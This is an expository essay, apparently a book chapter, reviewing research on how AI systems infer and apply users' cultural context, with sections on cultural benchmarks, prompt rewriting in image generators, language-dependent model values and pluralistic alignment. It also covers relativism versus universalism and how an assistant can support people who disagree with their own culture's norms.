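A system can identify the relevant culture but not use it when answering. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, tested the two abilities separately with 4,992 conversations set in ten countries. In most of them, a user asks about an image, for example what temperature or price it shows, and the right answer uses the units of the user's country. The team chose units because they are standard within a country, whereas norms vary from person to person. Clues to the user's country included the French shop Fnac and a French-format phone number.

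The models named the right country in about 80% of conversations with one clue and in almost all with two. Their use of the right units rose much more slowly with added clues, although their instructions were to answer in line with the user's background. When Miao and colleagues told the models to work out the background first and then answer, the best ones chose the right units about as reliably as they had named the country, but the smaller ones still lagged. The team tested open models and one inexpensive commercial model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so the strongest assistants may need less guidance.

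With no clues, most answers did not name a country. The United States was the most common guess, and one version of Qwen gave it 94% of the time. But the models mostly used metric units, which Americans seldom use in daily life, so a developer cannot identify a model's default culture from a single question.

Units are an easy case because knowing that a user is French is enough to choose a temperature scale, though it isn't enough to infer much about the user's boss. Even units have exceptions. The team left Britain out of the questions on distance and room size because people there mix two systems. Miao and colleagues also warn that heavy personalization can overlook people with two cultures, override what a user meant and reinforce stereotypes.

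### The octopus and the unfamiliar culture

Inference from clues works only if the system has some information about the culture the clues point to. Saha and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue that every system will encounter cultures it has no information about. They adapted it from a 2020 story about an octopus, which Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used to argue that a system cannot learn what words mean from text alone.

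In the new version, a storm strands two pairs of friends on two islands, with one friend from each pair on each island. They find an old telegraph cable, and the pairs take turns chatting over it. Each pair has its own shared past and way of talking. A very intelligent octopus that knows nothing about life above water taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in both pairs' messages. It then cuts the cable and replies to the first island in place of the friends on the second, and nobody notices. The pairs represent cultures, and the octopus represents an AI system built on a language model.

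Another shipwreck then strands a third pair. The person on the first island asks whether a friend is on the second, but the octopus has never observed them talking. Saha and colleagues consider four strategies.

| Strategy | What the octopus does | Counterpart in AI | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the newcomer away | Replies that the friend is not there | Refusing to serve people from unfamiliar cultures | Unfair to them, and the octopus understands too little to choose this on purpose |
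| Carry on as before | Replies using the patterns of the first two pairs | Fluent but wrong answers for cultures with little training data | The newcomer notices that the replies make no sense |
| Learn on a schedule | Alternates fixed periods of listening and replying | Occasional further training on cultural data | New people do not arrive on schedule |
| Notice and learn | Detects the unfamiliar pattern, keeps the conversation going, learns quickly and then replies | Meta-cultural competence | Nobody has yet settled how to build or test it |

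If the octopus carries on as before, the newcomer may at first blame the strange replies on an injury the friend suffered in the wreck. As more pairs arrive, more people receive nonsense and eventually suspect the cable. Saha and colleagues conclude that systems that cannot adapt will lose out to those that can. They think current research mostly relies on learning on a schedule, since it adds balanced cultural data or documents for the model to consult, then tests the model on the cultures covered.

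Their main premise is that nobody can finish this work. Any combination of attributes can define a culture, and they give dog lovers from Albuquerque as an example. A few cultures are very large, an enormous number are small, and all of them are changing, so a new test set will always reveal some culture that a model handles badly. They conclude that developers should aim for meta-cultural competence, the ability to notice that a culture is unfamiliar and learn how to deal with it.

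They add that nearly everyone belongs to at least one poorly served group. This is plausible. If a person belongs to 20 groups and each has an independent 10% chance of being poorly served, the chance that at least one is poorly served is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But the chances are not independent, because someone who is well served as an English speaker is more likely to be well served as an American and a graduate. Belonging to a poorly served group also harms people only when their request depends on that membership. A dog lover in Albuquerque probably gets good advice about dogs, while a speaker of a neglected language may get worse help with almost everything. The claim gives most people some reason to care about the problem, but it does not show that the problem affects them equally.

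The premise about coverage is convincing, but it does not follow that meta-cultural competence can replace cultural knowledge, because a system needs a good deal of knowledge to recognise that something is unfamiliar. Learning from the user also shifts work onto the people the system already serves worst. A Ghanaian who has to explain local office etiquette before getting advice about a boss is worse off than an American who does not.

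The prediction that poor systems will lose out is weaker still. Many of the people Cohere surveyed had switched to English to get better answers, so users can adapt to a system instead of abandoning it. The story also leaves out one of the best responses a real assistant has, which is to admit that it is unsure of the local custom and ask. The octopus can't do this because it is impersonating someone's friend and has to hide its ignorance.

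### Measuring awareness that customs vary

Saha and colleagues do include this kind of asking in their definition of meta-cultural competence for AI, which has two parts. Variational awareness is the ability to represent the range of practices that exist, even without knowing which group follows which. Explication and negotiation is the ability to make the system's assumptions and gaps clear and get the missing information from the user. A system does this efficiently if it needs little input.

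They propose to measure variational awareness through a model's uncertainty about an answer:

Uncertainty = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability the model gives to each possible answer, and Σ means the sum over all answers. About two thirds of countries drive on the right and one third on the left. If a question about driving does not name a country, a well-informed model should be uncertain, with a value of about 0.92 bits. Once the question names Kenya, the uncertainty should fall to nearly 0. Variational awareness is the average fall:

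Variational awareness = average over countries of (uncertainty with no country named − uncertainty with the country named)

As a demonstration, they put 25 everyday questions to a small Llama model, first with no country and then for each of five countries.

| Country | Average fall in uncertainty | Questions on which uncertainty fell | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | −0.023 | 40% | 44% |
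| India | −0.049 | 48% | 44% |
| Iran | −0.293 | 24% | 44% |
| Kenya | −0.114 | 40% | 48% |
| United States | 0.094 | 48% | 36% |

Naming the country lowered the model's uncertainty on fewer than half of the questions, even for the United States. Naming Iran usually raised it. Saha and colleagues interpret this as low awareness, but a model with little information about Iran arguably should become less certain when a question mentions it. A model can also raise its score by making confident mistakes. The model scored highest for awareness on the United States, where it answered the fewest questions correctly. A developer would have to report accuracy alongside the measure and would need the model's internal probabilities, which companies often keep private.

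The demonstration does not cover explication and negotiation, which appear only in conversation. A test using the question about the boss would have to check whether the system asks a useful question and how much its advice improves after the user answers.

### Tests over several turns

Several benchmarks now use conversations. Wu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *SocialCC*, wrote 3,060 scenarios covering 60 countries, in which two models play people from different cultures. In one, the tested model plays Sasha, a Moroccan programmer who is planning a project with Jim from Thailand. They have a Dutch colleague, Mary, who is not in the conversation. The test has three steps:

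1. Jim proposes working overtime on 27 April, which is King's Day, a Dutch national holiday. The test checks whether Sasha notices the problem.
2. Jim asks more directly about the date, to find out whether Sasha can identify the holiday.
3. Jim proposes something that conflicts with a value most Dutch people hold, such as the importance of leisure. The test checks whether Sasha finds a plan that gets the work done without the conflict.

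A third model scores the conversation. Llama 3.1-70B identified the problem in 68% of scenarios, and showed knowledge of the custom in 53% and of the value in 41%. It averaged 2.04 out of 3 on behaviour, with nearly all of its scores either 1 or 3. Qwen3-32B identified the problem in only 37% of scenarios but had a similar behaviour score of 1.96. Identifying a conflict unprompted and handling it seem to be fairly separate skills, or the behaviour score is too coarse to show the connection.

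Every scenario contains a conflict, so a model that objected to every proposal would score well on noticing conflicts. The values come from survey questions on which more than 80% of a country's respondents agreed, but Mary herself might be happy to work on a holiday, so Sasha would do best to ask her.

In *Culturally-Aware Conversations*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025) focus on style, such as how direct or formal a reply is. In their framework, the right style depends on culture, the situation and the relationship between the speakers, and raters from different cultures judge what is suitable. They found that the leading models of 2025 struggled to adapt. The framework suits the question about the boss well, because even in the same country, a junior employee in a meeting needs different words from an old friend of the boss over lunch.

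Conversations also give a system the chance to repair mistakes. In *NormGenesis*, Hong, Choi and Kim (2025) had GPT-4.1 write 10,800 dialogues in American English, Chinese and Korean as training data. A third of the dialogues follow a norm, a third break one, and in the rest someone breaks a norm and then makes amends. They trained one copy of a small OpenAI model on a sample of all three kinds and another copy on an older dataset, then had both continue 100 awkward conversations. People preferred the first copy's continuations 82% of the time.

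That result cannot show that the repair dialogues made the difference, since the two datasets differ in other ways. The most common order of repair was explanation, apology and then compensation in English, and sympathy, apology and then explanation in Korean. Because GPT-4.1 wrote the dialogues with guidance from experts, this pattern is not a record of how Koreans and Americans apologise.

The largest recent test, *CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), is closer to ordinary use of an assistant. A model plays users from 58 groups in ten East and Southeast Asian countries who want help with practical matters such as food, housing and ceremonies. The user reveals information gradually, and the assistant does not see the list of taboos and hazards that the judge will check. In one conversation, a Malaysian Chinese father wants written terms from a hotel for a morning tea ceremony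 at his child's wedding. After two replies, he points out that the assistant has missed the fire risk from incense, and the assistant then helps him raise this with the manager and the elders.

Each of 18 assistants had 14,610 conversations, half in English and half in a local language. The judge scored helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness from 1 to 5, and recorded whether the assistant avoided every taboo and hazard on the list. The table shows the results for five of the assistants and the average for all 18.

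| Assistant | Average score | Conversations with no taboo or hazard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 4.28 | 87.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.11 | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 3.56 | 75.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.51 | 77.9% |
| Mistral Small | 3.25 | 68.4% |
| Average of all 18 | 3.73 | 81.2% |

Even these fairly recent models broke at least one of the hidden rules in almost a fifth of conversations. The ranking is less certain because GPT-5 mini, which came first, also played the users and judged the answers. Tan and colleagues compared its judgements with those of 42 people from the relevant regions and found that 90.1% were within one point of the human consensus, but the top and bottom assistants were also only one point apart. The human raters also assessed conversations in which the assistant had received the hidden information, so the check cannot show whether GPT-5 mini favours its own style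 over that of other companies' models.

Scenarios with added cultural friction or hidden taboos lowered scores by only 0.04 to 0.08 points. Either these additions were mild or most of the difficulty was in giving practical help at all. GPT-5 mini's scores differed by up to 0.165 points between groups, and were lower for groups such as Tamil Hindus and Indian Muslims in Southeast Asia. Using the local language raised the Gemini models' scores by 0.10 to 0.25 but lowered the scores of some other models, including DeepSeek V3.1, so a developer would have to check each language separately.

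### When adaptation is unwanted

These tests mostly reward a model for taking culture into account, so they would rarely catch one that does so against the user's wishes. For example, Zhou and colleagues noted that people may want technology to understand their dialect without writing in it. A reply that imitates someone's speech can sound like mockery, and a person who asks for help in dialect may need an email to their boss in standard language. A system should therefore be able to understand a user's dialect without copying it, and copy it only when there is some sign that the user wants that.

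Adaptation can also happen where the user cannot see it. In many commercial image generators, a language model rewrites each request before the image model receives it. Users usually cannot turn this step off, and the companies' websites do not show the rewritten text. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) examines this rewriting in OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image 1.5 and Google's Imagen 4.

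They began with 280 short descriptions of everyday scenes, such as "a living room". They submitted each one in English with no country, then for 31 combinations of language and place, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. That made 8,960 prompts in 15 languages. Software measured how much the meaning of the rewritten text for each place differed from the default, which was the rewritten text for no place, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The United States was closest to the default in all three systems, at 0.21 to 0.31, and Finland reached 0.47. Part of this gap may come from language, because the American prompts were in English like the default ones and the Finnish prompts were not.

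A difference is not a fault in itself, since someone who asks for a living room in Italy presumably wants it to look Italian. The team therefore also measured flattening, the use of the same few details for every subject:

Flattening = (share of added words that are distinctive of the place + share of prompts containing at least one of its ten most distinctive words) ÷ 2

If 20% of the words added for a place are distinctive and at least one of its top ten appears in 90% of the prompts, the score is 0.55. Swiss and Nordic settings had the highest scores. Between 77% and 96% of their rewritten prompts contained at least one of the ten words, such as "snow", "alpine" or "chalet", even when the subject was advertising or politics. Rewritten prompts for Mexico included sombreros and mariachi bands, and those for Egypt included pyramids and hieroglyphs. Rich European countries were thus among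 the most flattened, contrary to the common assumption that AI systems stereotype only non-Western cultures.

Urman and colleagues tested whether the rewriting caused stereotyped images by giving original and rewritten prompts to two open image models that don't rewrite prompts themselves. Flattening was higher with the rewritten prompts, rising from 0.75 to 0.86 in one model and from 0.85 to 0.98 in the other. Only the rewritten prompts made kangaroos and the outback typical of the Australian images, and pubs and cobblestones typical of the British ones. India was a partial exception, because the models added bindis and dhotis to the images even when given the original prompts.

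This is good evidence of causation because the same image models produced both sets of images. But the main experiment covered only four English-speaking settings, with a smaller follow-up on Switzerland, and the team used an AI model to describe the images. The result gives developers a reason to test the whole product, since an image model that passes a test for stereotypes may still receive stereotyped instructions. Showing users the rewritten prompt and letting them edit it would also allow a Finnish user, for example, to remove a stereotyped detail such as snow.

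### Whether variation between languages is competence

Language is one of the easiest clues for a system to detect, and models answer differently in different languages. Some of this variation may be adaptation to local norms, and some may be an unintended result of training.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (*Beyond Surface Cues*, 2026) looked for cultural content in 89,253 outputs from 12 models in English, French and Chinese. The models wrote stories and news reports about people in 18 occupations, or picked a gendered label for each occupation. An AI system then extracted cultural details, such as foods, festivals and place names, and rated each detail's relevance to each of the three cultures from 1 to 7. Details from French texts scored highest for France, and the same held for the other two languages.

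The team then trained a simple program to guess which language a detail came from. It was right 99.1% of the time with the original wording, 72.1% after translation into English, and 55.8% after the team also replaced the names with a neutral marker. Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. Much of what looks like cultural grounding therefore consists of wording and names. Changing the names in a story is easy, and a model that does only this has adapted very little. Names are still part of culture, though, and a Chinese reader may well prefer a story set in Beijing to one set in Boston. The AI system also found cultural details in only 6.6% of the stories and reports.

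Variation in gender roles is harder to defend as adaptation. In English, the models strongly followed stereotypes about which jobs men and women do when they had to pick a label, but much less when they wrote stories. In Chinese, they produced moderate to strong stereotypes in every task, though nothing in the results suggests that Chinese readers had asked for more stereotyping. Feng and colleagues conclude that such scores depend on the language and the task and are not stable properties of a model.

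Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) analysed 309,815 real conversations with three versions of its assistant Claude in the 20 most common languages on its website. In each conversation, the user had asked for something without a single right answer. A program recorded which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, Claude expressed in each one. The researchers reduced these values to four scales, including one from warmth to rigour, and adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

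Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, where it was more likely to joke and to affirm people's ideas. It leaned most towards rigour in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of its quality. The company does not know which properties of the training data cause the differences, how much of the variation is desirable, or what kinds of variation users want.

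The four scales account for only about 15% of the variation that remained after those adjustments. The Decoder notes that a Claude model also assigned the value labels, and that Anthropic tested the labels for language bias but could not fully rule it out. If the labelling model detects warmth more readily in Hindi, for example, that could produce part of the pattern.

The business plan example suggests a way to tell competence from inconsistency. A gentler tone in Hindi may suit the way many Hindi speakers give criticism, and a bilingual person could read both replies and find each polite. But if only the Russian speaker learns that the plan will run out of money, the Hindi speaker gets worse advice. An AI can show competence by varying its manner between languages if their speakers want that, but it needs a factual reason to change the substance of its assessment, such as different tax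 laws where the two people live.

Models' answers to political questions can fail this test as well. *Clash of Languages* (2026) reports that models' political neutrality shifts with the language of the prompt. The study used 16 languages and topics such as climate change. A person who asks the same political question in Greek and in Spanish has no reason to want one answer to be more neutral than the other.

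If a model's answers varied between languages mainly because of culture, the variation should at least resemble the differences between populations. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, compared a model's moral and civic judgements in several languages with the World Values Survey and a similar European survey. The model's judgements varied by language but did not preserve the moral differences between countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by studying judgements about everyday behaviour in both English and local languages. Developers should therefore not assume that a model has adapted to Turkish norms just because its Turkish answers differ from its English ones.

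### Thick outputs

Comparing averages between languages cannot show whether a reply suited the person who received it. *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* proposes judging replies one at a time, and calls those that carry cultural meaning as well as correct facts "thick outputs". The idea comes from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who contrasted a twitch of the eyelid with a wink. The two look identical, but only the wink is a message, and an observer has to understand the situation to tell them apart.

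Silence in a meeting raises the same problem. If an employee says "my boss went quiet when I objected", the silence may mean anger, careful thought or a polite refusal. An AI system could give the thin answer that silence often signals disagreement in some countries, or a thick one that considers what the employee had said, who else was in the room and how the boss usually behaves.

The proposal sets three necessary conditions for cultural alignment:

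- **A bounded representation of the culture.** The model needs a picture of the particular setting it will serve, such as meetings in Singaporean companies, because culture becomes more complicated the closer one looks and no model can capture all of it.
- **The capacity for thick outputs.** It must be able to express layers of meaning, including respect, hierarchy and relationships.
- **Anchoring in the prompt.** The reply must reflect the context and intention that the user expressed or implied.

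A model could meet the first two conditions and still fail, for instance by explaining Singaporean hierarchy at length to someone whose boss is a close friend. Under this proposal, cultural alignment is therefore a property of single interactions, not of a model, and users give an output its cultural meaning. The recommended evaluation methods are feedback from varied groups of users and ethnography, in which researchers observe how people use a system in real settings.

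The anchoring condition fits the evidence well, because the models in Miao and colleagues' tests often had the relevant knowledge and failed to connect it to the user. But the proposal includes no experiment, and it does not explain how to anchor a reply when the prompt is as short as "How do I disagree with my boss?" That question gives a model almost nothing to interpret. A culturally detailed answer would be guesswork, so asking the user a short question first would be more useful.

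It also goes too far in denying that alignment can be a property of a model. A developer has to decide whether to release a system, and a hospital whether to buy it, before their users have talked to it. Both need an estimate of how often its replies will suit people, which they can get by having members of the target community judge a large sample of realistic exchanges. A good average would not guarantee any single reply, just as a doctor's good record does not guarantee that the next consultation will go well.

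## What a system should do when values conflict

Members of a community can judge whether a reply suits them, but on some questions they will disagree because their values differ. Suppose a woman tells an assistant that her mother can no longer live alone, and asks whether she has a duty to take her in. In some families, relatives would think her cruel for choosing a care home, while in others the mother would hate to depend on her daughter. Views on this differ between cultures and between neighbouring families. Medical facts matter to the decision, but they cannot settle whether she has that duty.

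### Describing, respecting and endorsing a norm

An assistant can do three things with the norm that children should care for their parents at home:

- **Describe it**, by reporting that most people in the woman's town hold this view.
- **Respect it in advice**, by treating it as part of her situation. If she has chosen a care home, the assistant might help her explain the choice to an aunt who will disapprove.
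- **Endorse it**, by telling her that she owes this to her mother.

Describing a norm, giving advice about it and endorsing it need different standards. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) sorts utterances by what a speaker does with them and gives each kind its own test. An assertion is valid if it matches the world. Advice depends on how well the speaker understands cause and effect and on whether it fits the listener's wants or needs, and it is correct only if the listener has reason to pursue the goal. A survey could therefore check the assistant's description of the norm. The assistant's advice about the aunt is good if it helps the woman with something she has reason to want, whether or not the aunt is right. An endorsement of the duty is harder to check because its validity depends on whether the duty exists.

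People can hear a description as an endorsement. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel build on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative conversation, which ask speakers to be truthful, relevant, clear and suitably informative. If someone asks "What should I do?" and the whole answer is "most people here take their parents in," they will hear a recommendation because they expect the answer to be relevant. The assistant can avoid this by adding that opinion is divided, or by asking what the mother wants. What satisfies a maxim varies with context, so the same sentence might imply more or less in Korean, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel limit their analysis to English.

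### Why popularity does not settle the matter

In the earlier example of an invented population, 60% of people agreed that adult children should take in their elderly parents. This alone doesn't imply that an assistant should urge people to do so. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as that a system should promote whatever most people in a society value. This premise is hard to defend because majorities in many societies once accepted slavery or opposed votes for women, and a system that promoted their values would have worked against the people who changed those values.

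People can also hold a value without wanting a machine to promote it. Someone may believe firmly in a duty to parents but think that families, not a software company, should teach it. Promotion could also change the opinions it was meant to reflect. If an assistant with millions of users recommended care at home to all of them, the next survey might find 70% in favour, and the developer might then mistake its own influence for public support.

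A norm's popularity still matters, because it helps predict how relatives will react and because people who live in a society have a better claim to shape its norms than a foreign company does. These are good reasons to describe the norm fairly and respect it in advice, but weaker reasons to endorse it.

The same reasoning applies to the developer's own values, which are not right just because its staff share them. Lu (2026) argues in *Meta-ethics and AI* that the ethics of current systems is an extension of their designers' ethics, since engineers decide which framework a product follows. Telling a system to follow local opinion is one of those decisions, so the developer remains responsible for the result.

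### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment means designing a system to accommodate several sets of values instead of one. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms, which would lead to quite different answers for the woman.

Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, political science's term for the ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. The assistant would explain that some people think children owe their parents care at home, others think the duty is to arrange good care wherever it takes place, and others expect more from the state. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Developers may add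 restrictions, such as safety rules.

The weak point is counting popular answers as reasonable. In some societies, many people think that care is the job of daughters and daughters-in-law, not sons. Because this view is popular, it would fall inside the window, and the assistant would present it to the woman as a reasonable option. A developer who excludes it makes a moral judgement that can't be derived from polls.

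The approach can also create false balance on matters of fact, for example by giving equal space to the view that a person with advanced dementia is safe alone all day. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that models struggle to do this. A range of opinions may also be less useful than a plan to a woman whose mother leaves hospital tomorrow.

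Steerable pluralism means that a system can faithfully reflect a perspective the user requests. The woman might ask how a Confucian scholar, a Catholic priest or her own aunt would see the question. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes cultural alignment as a popular use of steerable pluralism, and cultural prompting is a simple way to attempt it. This approach suits a user who knows which tradition she wants to consult.

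Having a model answer from a chosen perspective fails when the model reproduces only a stereotype of the tradition. A model playing a Confucian might recite the duty to obey parents and leave out that Confucian texts also tell children to object when a parent is wrong. The approach also fails when someone other than the user chooses the perspective. A company that set its assistant to "traditional family values" for a whole country would steer users there without their knowledge. Developers must also decide which perspectives to forbid, which requires them to judge what is reasonable.

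Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a reference population gives it. For the invented population, the assistant would tell 60% of people who asked that they should take in their parents. This helps a researcher test a questionnaire on simulated respondents. It works badly as advice, because two sisters who asked separately could get opposite answers about the same mother. Sorensen and colleagues also point out that such a system would voice harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and that someone has to choose the population.

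A model that matches a population's overall opinions can also be badly wrong about the groups within it, as *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* shows with a hypothetical case. A version of that case could involve the duty to care for one's parents, in a country where half of adults are older and half are younger. If 80% of the older half and 20% of the younger half believe in the duty, but a model swaps the two figures, its national figure is still correct at 50%. The usual measure of error here is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. It is 0 for the country but 0.6 for each age group.

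The training that turns a model into an assistant seems to work against this form. Sorensen and colleagues compared several early models with national survey answers before and after such training. For Google's small Gemma model, the Jensen–Shannon distance from the Japanese public rose from 0.33 to 0.51, while the Japanese and American publics were only 0.26 apart. Every other model they tested on these questions also moved away from the public, some only slightly. The models are long out of date, and the result matters more for simulating a population than for giving advice, where consistent answers aren't a fault.

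Researchers have paid least attention to presenting a range of views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* sorted 29 papers by form and by the people each paper used as its reference, counting some more than once. Of the 38 entries, 18 concerned matching a population, 16 steering and four presenting a range. Newer work may make it easier to build systems that present a range. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to give several perspectives, whereas an earlier method needed several community-specific models and another to merge their outputs.

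For the woman's question, combining the forms would work better than using any one alone. The assistant could briefly set out the main views, report how opinion is divided if it has good figures, offer to explore one tradition in depth, and help with the practical decisions whatever she chooses.

### How narrow models' default answers are

Models can often express different values when asked, but their default answers are very similar. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) compared 21 models with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited samples representative of each country by age, gender, education and region.

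The team, mostly Meta employees, prepared 60 everyday requests for things like travel recommendations or help with writing. Participants chose among four answers to each request: two that leaned towards opposite values, a balanced one, and a Llama model's default answer. For most requests, the opposite values came from the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map, traditional–secular and survival–self-expression.

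Answers at the secular or self-expression end of an axis scored 1, balanced answers 0.5, and answers at the opposite end 0. A person's score on each axis was the average score of the answers they chose, excluding any from Llama. The models answered the same requests freely, and GPT-4o classified which way each answer leaned. In a check, its classifications matched the team's own labels 80% to 91% of the time.

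In every country, people's scores centred on the balanced point and spread widely. In English, all 21 models fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side. Zhang and colleagues report that the models' answers align with 41% of human preferences, meaning that 41% of people scored at least as high on both axes as the lowest model scores. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

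The difference in spread comes partly from the method. Each person saw only 20 of the 60 requests, or about seven per axis if the axes had equal shares, while a model's score averages its answers to all 60. Someone who picked at random among the three scored answers would often end up near 0.35 or 0.65 instead of 0.5, so even people with identical tastes would look varied. But chance cannot explain why all the models fell on the same side.

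This uniformity makes it harder to train models for pluralism, because raters can choose only from the answers they are offered. In the team's example, a person tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. They might want comfort that draws on their faith, but they cannot show that preference if every candidate answer is secular.

On average, sets of four answers sampled in the usual way included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. When the team instead asked a single model to write four answers representing diverse values, these figures rose to 60% and 53%. With data collected this way, four common methods of adapting models learned people's preferences better at both ends of both value axes. Answers from one model prompted this way were more useful as training data than ordinary samples from 21 models.

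Zhang and colleagues used the technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, so developers can see how much people disagree about the answers to a given request. Training on such data could help a model offer the woman both an answer that favors duty and one that gives more weight to her independence. Developers cannot use the data to determine which answer she should follow, and the dataset includes no country in Africa or East Asia.

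### Relativism, universalism and positions between them

Some requests force a system to take a side, even if only by refusing. A developer then needs a view on whether any values hold across cultures.

A relativist believes that moral claims are true only relative to a culture's standards, so nobody can judge from outside all cultures whether care at home is a duty. People who apply this view to AI usually conclude that a system should follow local norms. Their best support is the long record of people mistaking their own customs for universal truths. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) gives the example of anthropology, which developed many of its concepts in the service of colonial governments and forced other peoples into outsiders' categories. Schmer-Galunder argues that AI researchers are now making similar mistakes.

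One such mistake is to assume that a person is a separate individual with private preferences. In the African philosophy of Ubuntu, rights and responsibilities come from people's dependence on one another. An assistant that begins by asking the woman "What do you want?" has already taken a position on what she owes her mother. Outsiders can also mistake reasonable behavior for irrationality. Schmer-Galunder retells Clifford Geertz's account of cockfights in Bali, where a man might bet much of a year's income on a bird that was likely to lose, out of loyalty to his allies and to save face.

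These examples support humility better than they support relativism. Calling the colonial categories mistaken assumes there was something to get right. Relativism also gives an intolerant culture no reason to become tolerant, since tolerance would then bind only the cultures that already value it. And it doesn't help choose which culture's standard to apply when the woman lives in Toronto, her mother in Seoul and her brother in Berlin.

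Universalists hold that at least some moral claims apply to everyone. They can point to people who suffer under a norm, such as an old woman whose family locks her in a room. She suffers whatever the neighbours believe, and it would be strange to tell her that this is wrong only in other countries. Universalism also makes better sense of reformers such as the opponents of slavery, who thought their own societies were wrong. That view would be a contradiction if a society's standards defined what is right.

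People agree most easily on principles too general to settle a case, which is a difficulty for universalists. Nearly everyone accepts that children should respect their parents, but people appeal to that principle both for and against moving a parent into a care home. A developer that has to fill in the details will be tempted to use the values of its own staff.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, looks for a way between these positions. He argues that the central task is to identify fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to discover which moral principles are true. One test of fairness, from the philosopher John Rawls, is whether people would accept a set of rules if they did not know their own place in society. Someone who might turn out to be the daughter, the mother or the disapproving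 aunt would probably want an assistant that gives accurate information, helps nobody coerce anyone else, and leaves the decision about care to the family. She could choose these rules without deciding whether the duty exists.

Gabriel has since put more weight on process. The abstract of a talk at the University of Oxford proposes aligning systems with principles that emerge from fair processes, because developers need to justify how a system operates to the people it affects. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Gabriel argues that where norms of justice apply to an AI system, it must support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off. Unlike a poll, a fair process lets participants hear objections and change their minds. But somebody has to decide who takes part, and no company could easily run such a process in every country.

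Kasirzadeh and Gabriel take a similar approach to manners. What counts as civil varies between societies, and under some conventions people at the bottom of a hierarchy of sex, race or caste must show respect in humiliating ways. They recommend that systems follow the conventions that really express respect, tolerance and consideration. They also cite minimum standards that different theories of democracy share, such as not insulting or threatening people. An assistant could therefore write to the aunt in honorific language, but should not address a servant in words that mark them as low caste. Some cases are still hard because honorifics also mark rank, and people disagree about when deference becomes submission.

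*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm, and that users and communities should decide what a system helps them achieve. The team, which includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, accepts that a good life differs between cultures and individuals. It rejects both paternalism, in which a system nudges people towards a hidden ideal, and a naive relativism, in which a system satisfies any preference.

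Laukkonen and colleagues treat consent as decisive. A user may authorise a system to hold them to goals they have chosen, but nobody else may impose those goals on their behalf. If the woman says that being a dutiful daughter matters most to her, the assistant can remind her of this when she is worn out and tempted to stop visiting. The proposal is less helpful when a user and a community both claim the right to decide. Laukkonen and colleagues favour many centres of oversight over a single authority, which spreads power but does not by itself settle a dispute between a daughter and her family.

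The most defensible policy for a company that serves many societies is to set the same minimum standards everywhere and allow variation above them. Its assistant can give accurate information and refuse to help with violence or coercion in every society, while adapting its manners, examples and emphasis. On contested duties such as caring for parents, the assistant should help people think and act without taking a side, unless they ask it to argue for one.

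### Members who disagree with their own culture

If the woman does not want to give up her job to care for her mother, an assistant aligned with the majority view in her country would repeat what her relatives already tell her, even though she may have turned to it because nobody around her would listen.

Models are also likely to describe a culture inaccurately by understating how common dissent is, since their imitations of community members in Yao and colleagues' study varied less than the real members did. An assistant with the same tendency might tell the woman that everyone in her position takes their mother in, although some of her neighbours privately share her doubts.

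Dissenters do not always want more independence. In a place where most people with dementia live in care homes, a son who wants to leave his job to look after his father also departs from the norm. An assistant that kept steering him towards professional care would impose the majority's values on him. Zhang and colleagues found a lean towards secular and self-expressive values, so this may be the more common error in English.

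An assistant can support a dissenter without encouraging her to break with her family. A woman who refuses to take in her mother may lose her relatives' help with her children, and the assistant bears none of the consequences. Practical advice that respects the norm can serve her well. The assistant can help her predict how people will react, suggest a compromise such as paid help at home, and look for arguments within her tradition, which may persuade an aunt better than talk of self-fulfilment.

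The mother herself may want to stay in her own home, or dread living with her daughter, and neither the majority's norm nor the daughter's objection to it is a reason to decide this for her. An assistant should ask early what the mother wants if the daughter has not mentioned it.

When someone is in danger, for instance because relatives will not let her leave the house, the assistant should not weigh her safety against local custom. It still needs local knowledge to help her, because the police would protect her in some places and send her back in others.

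### What developers allow to vary by place

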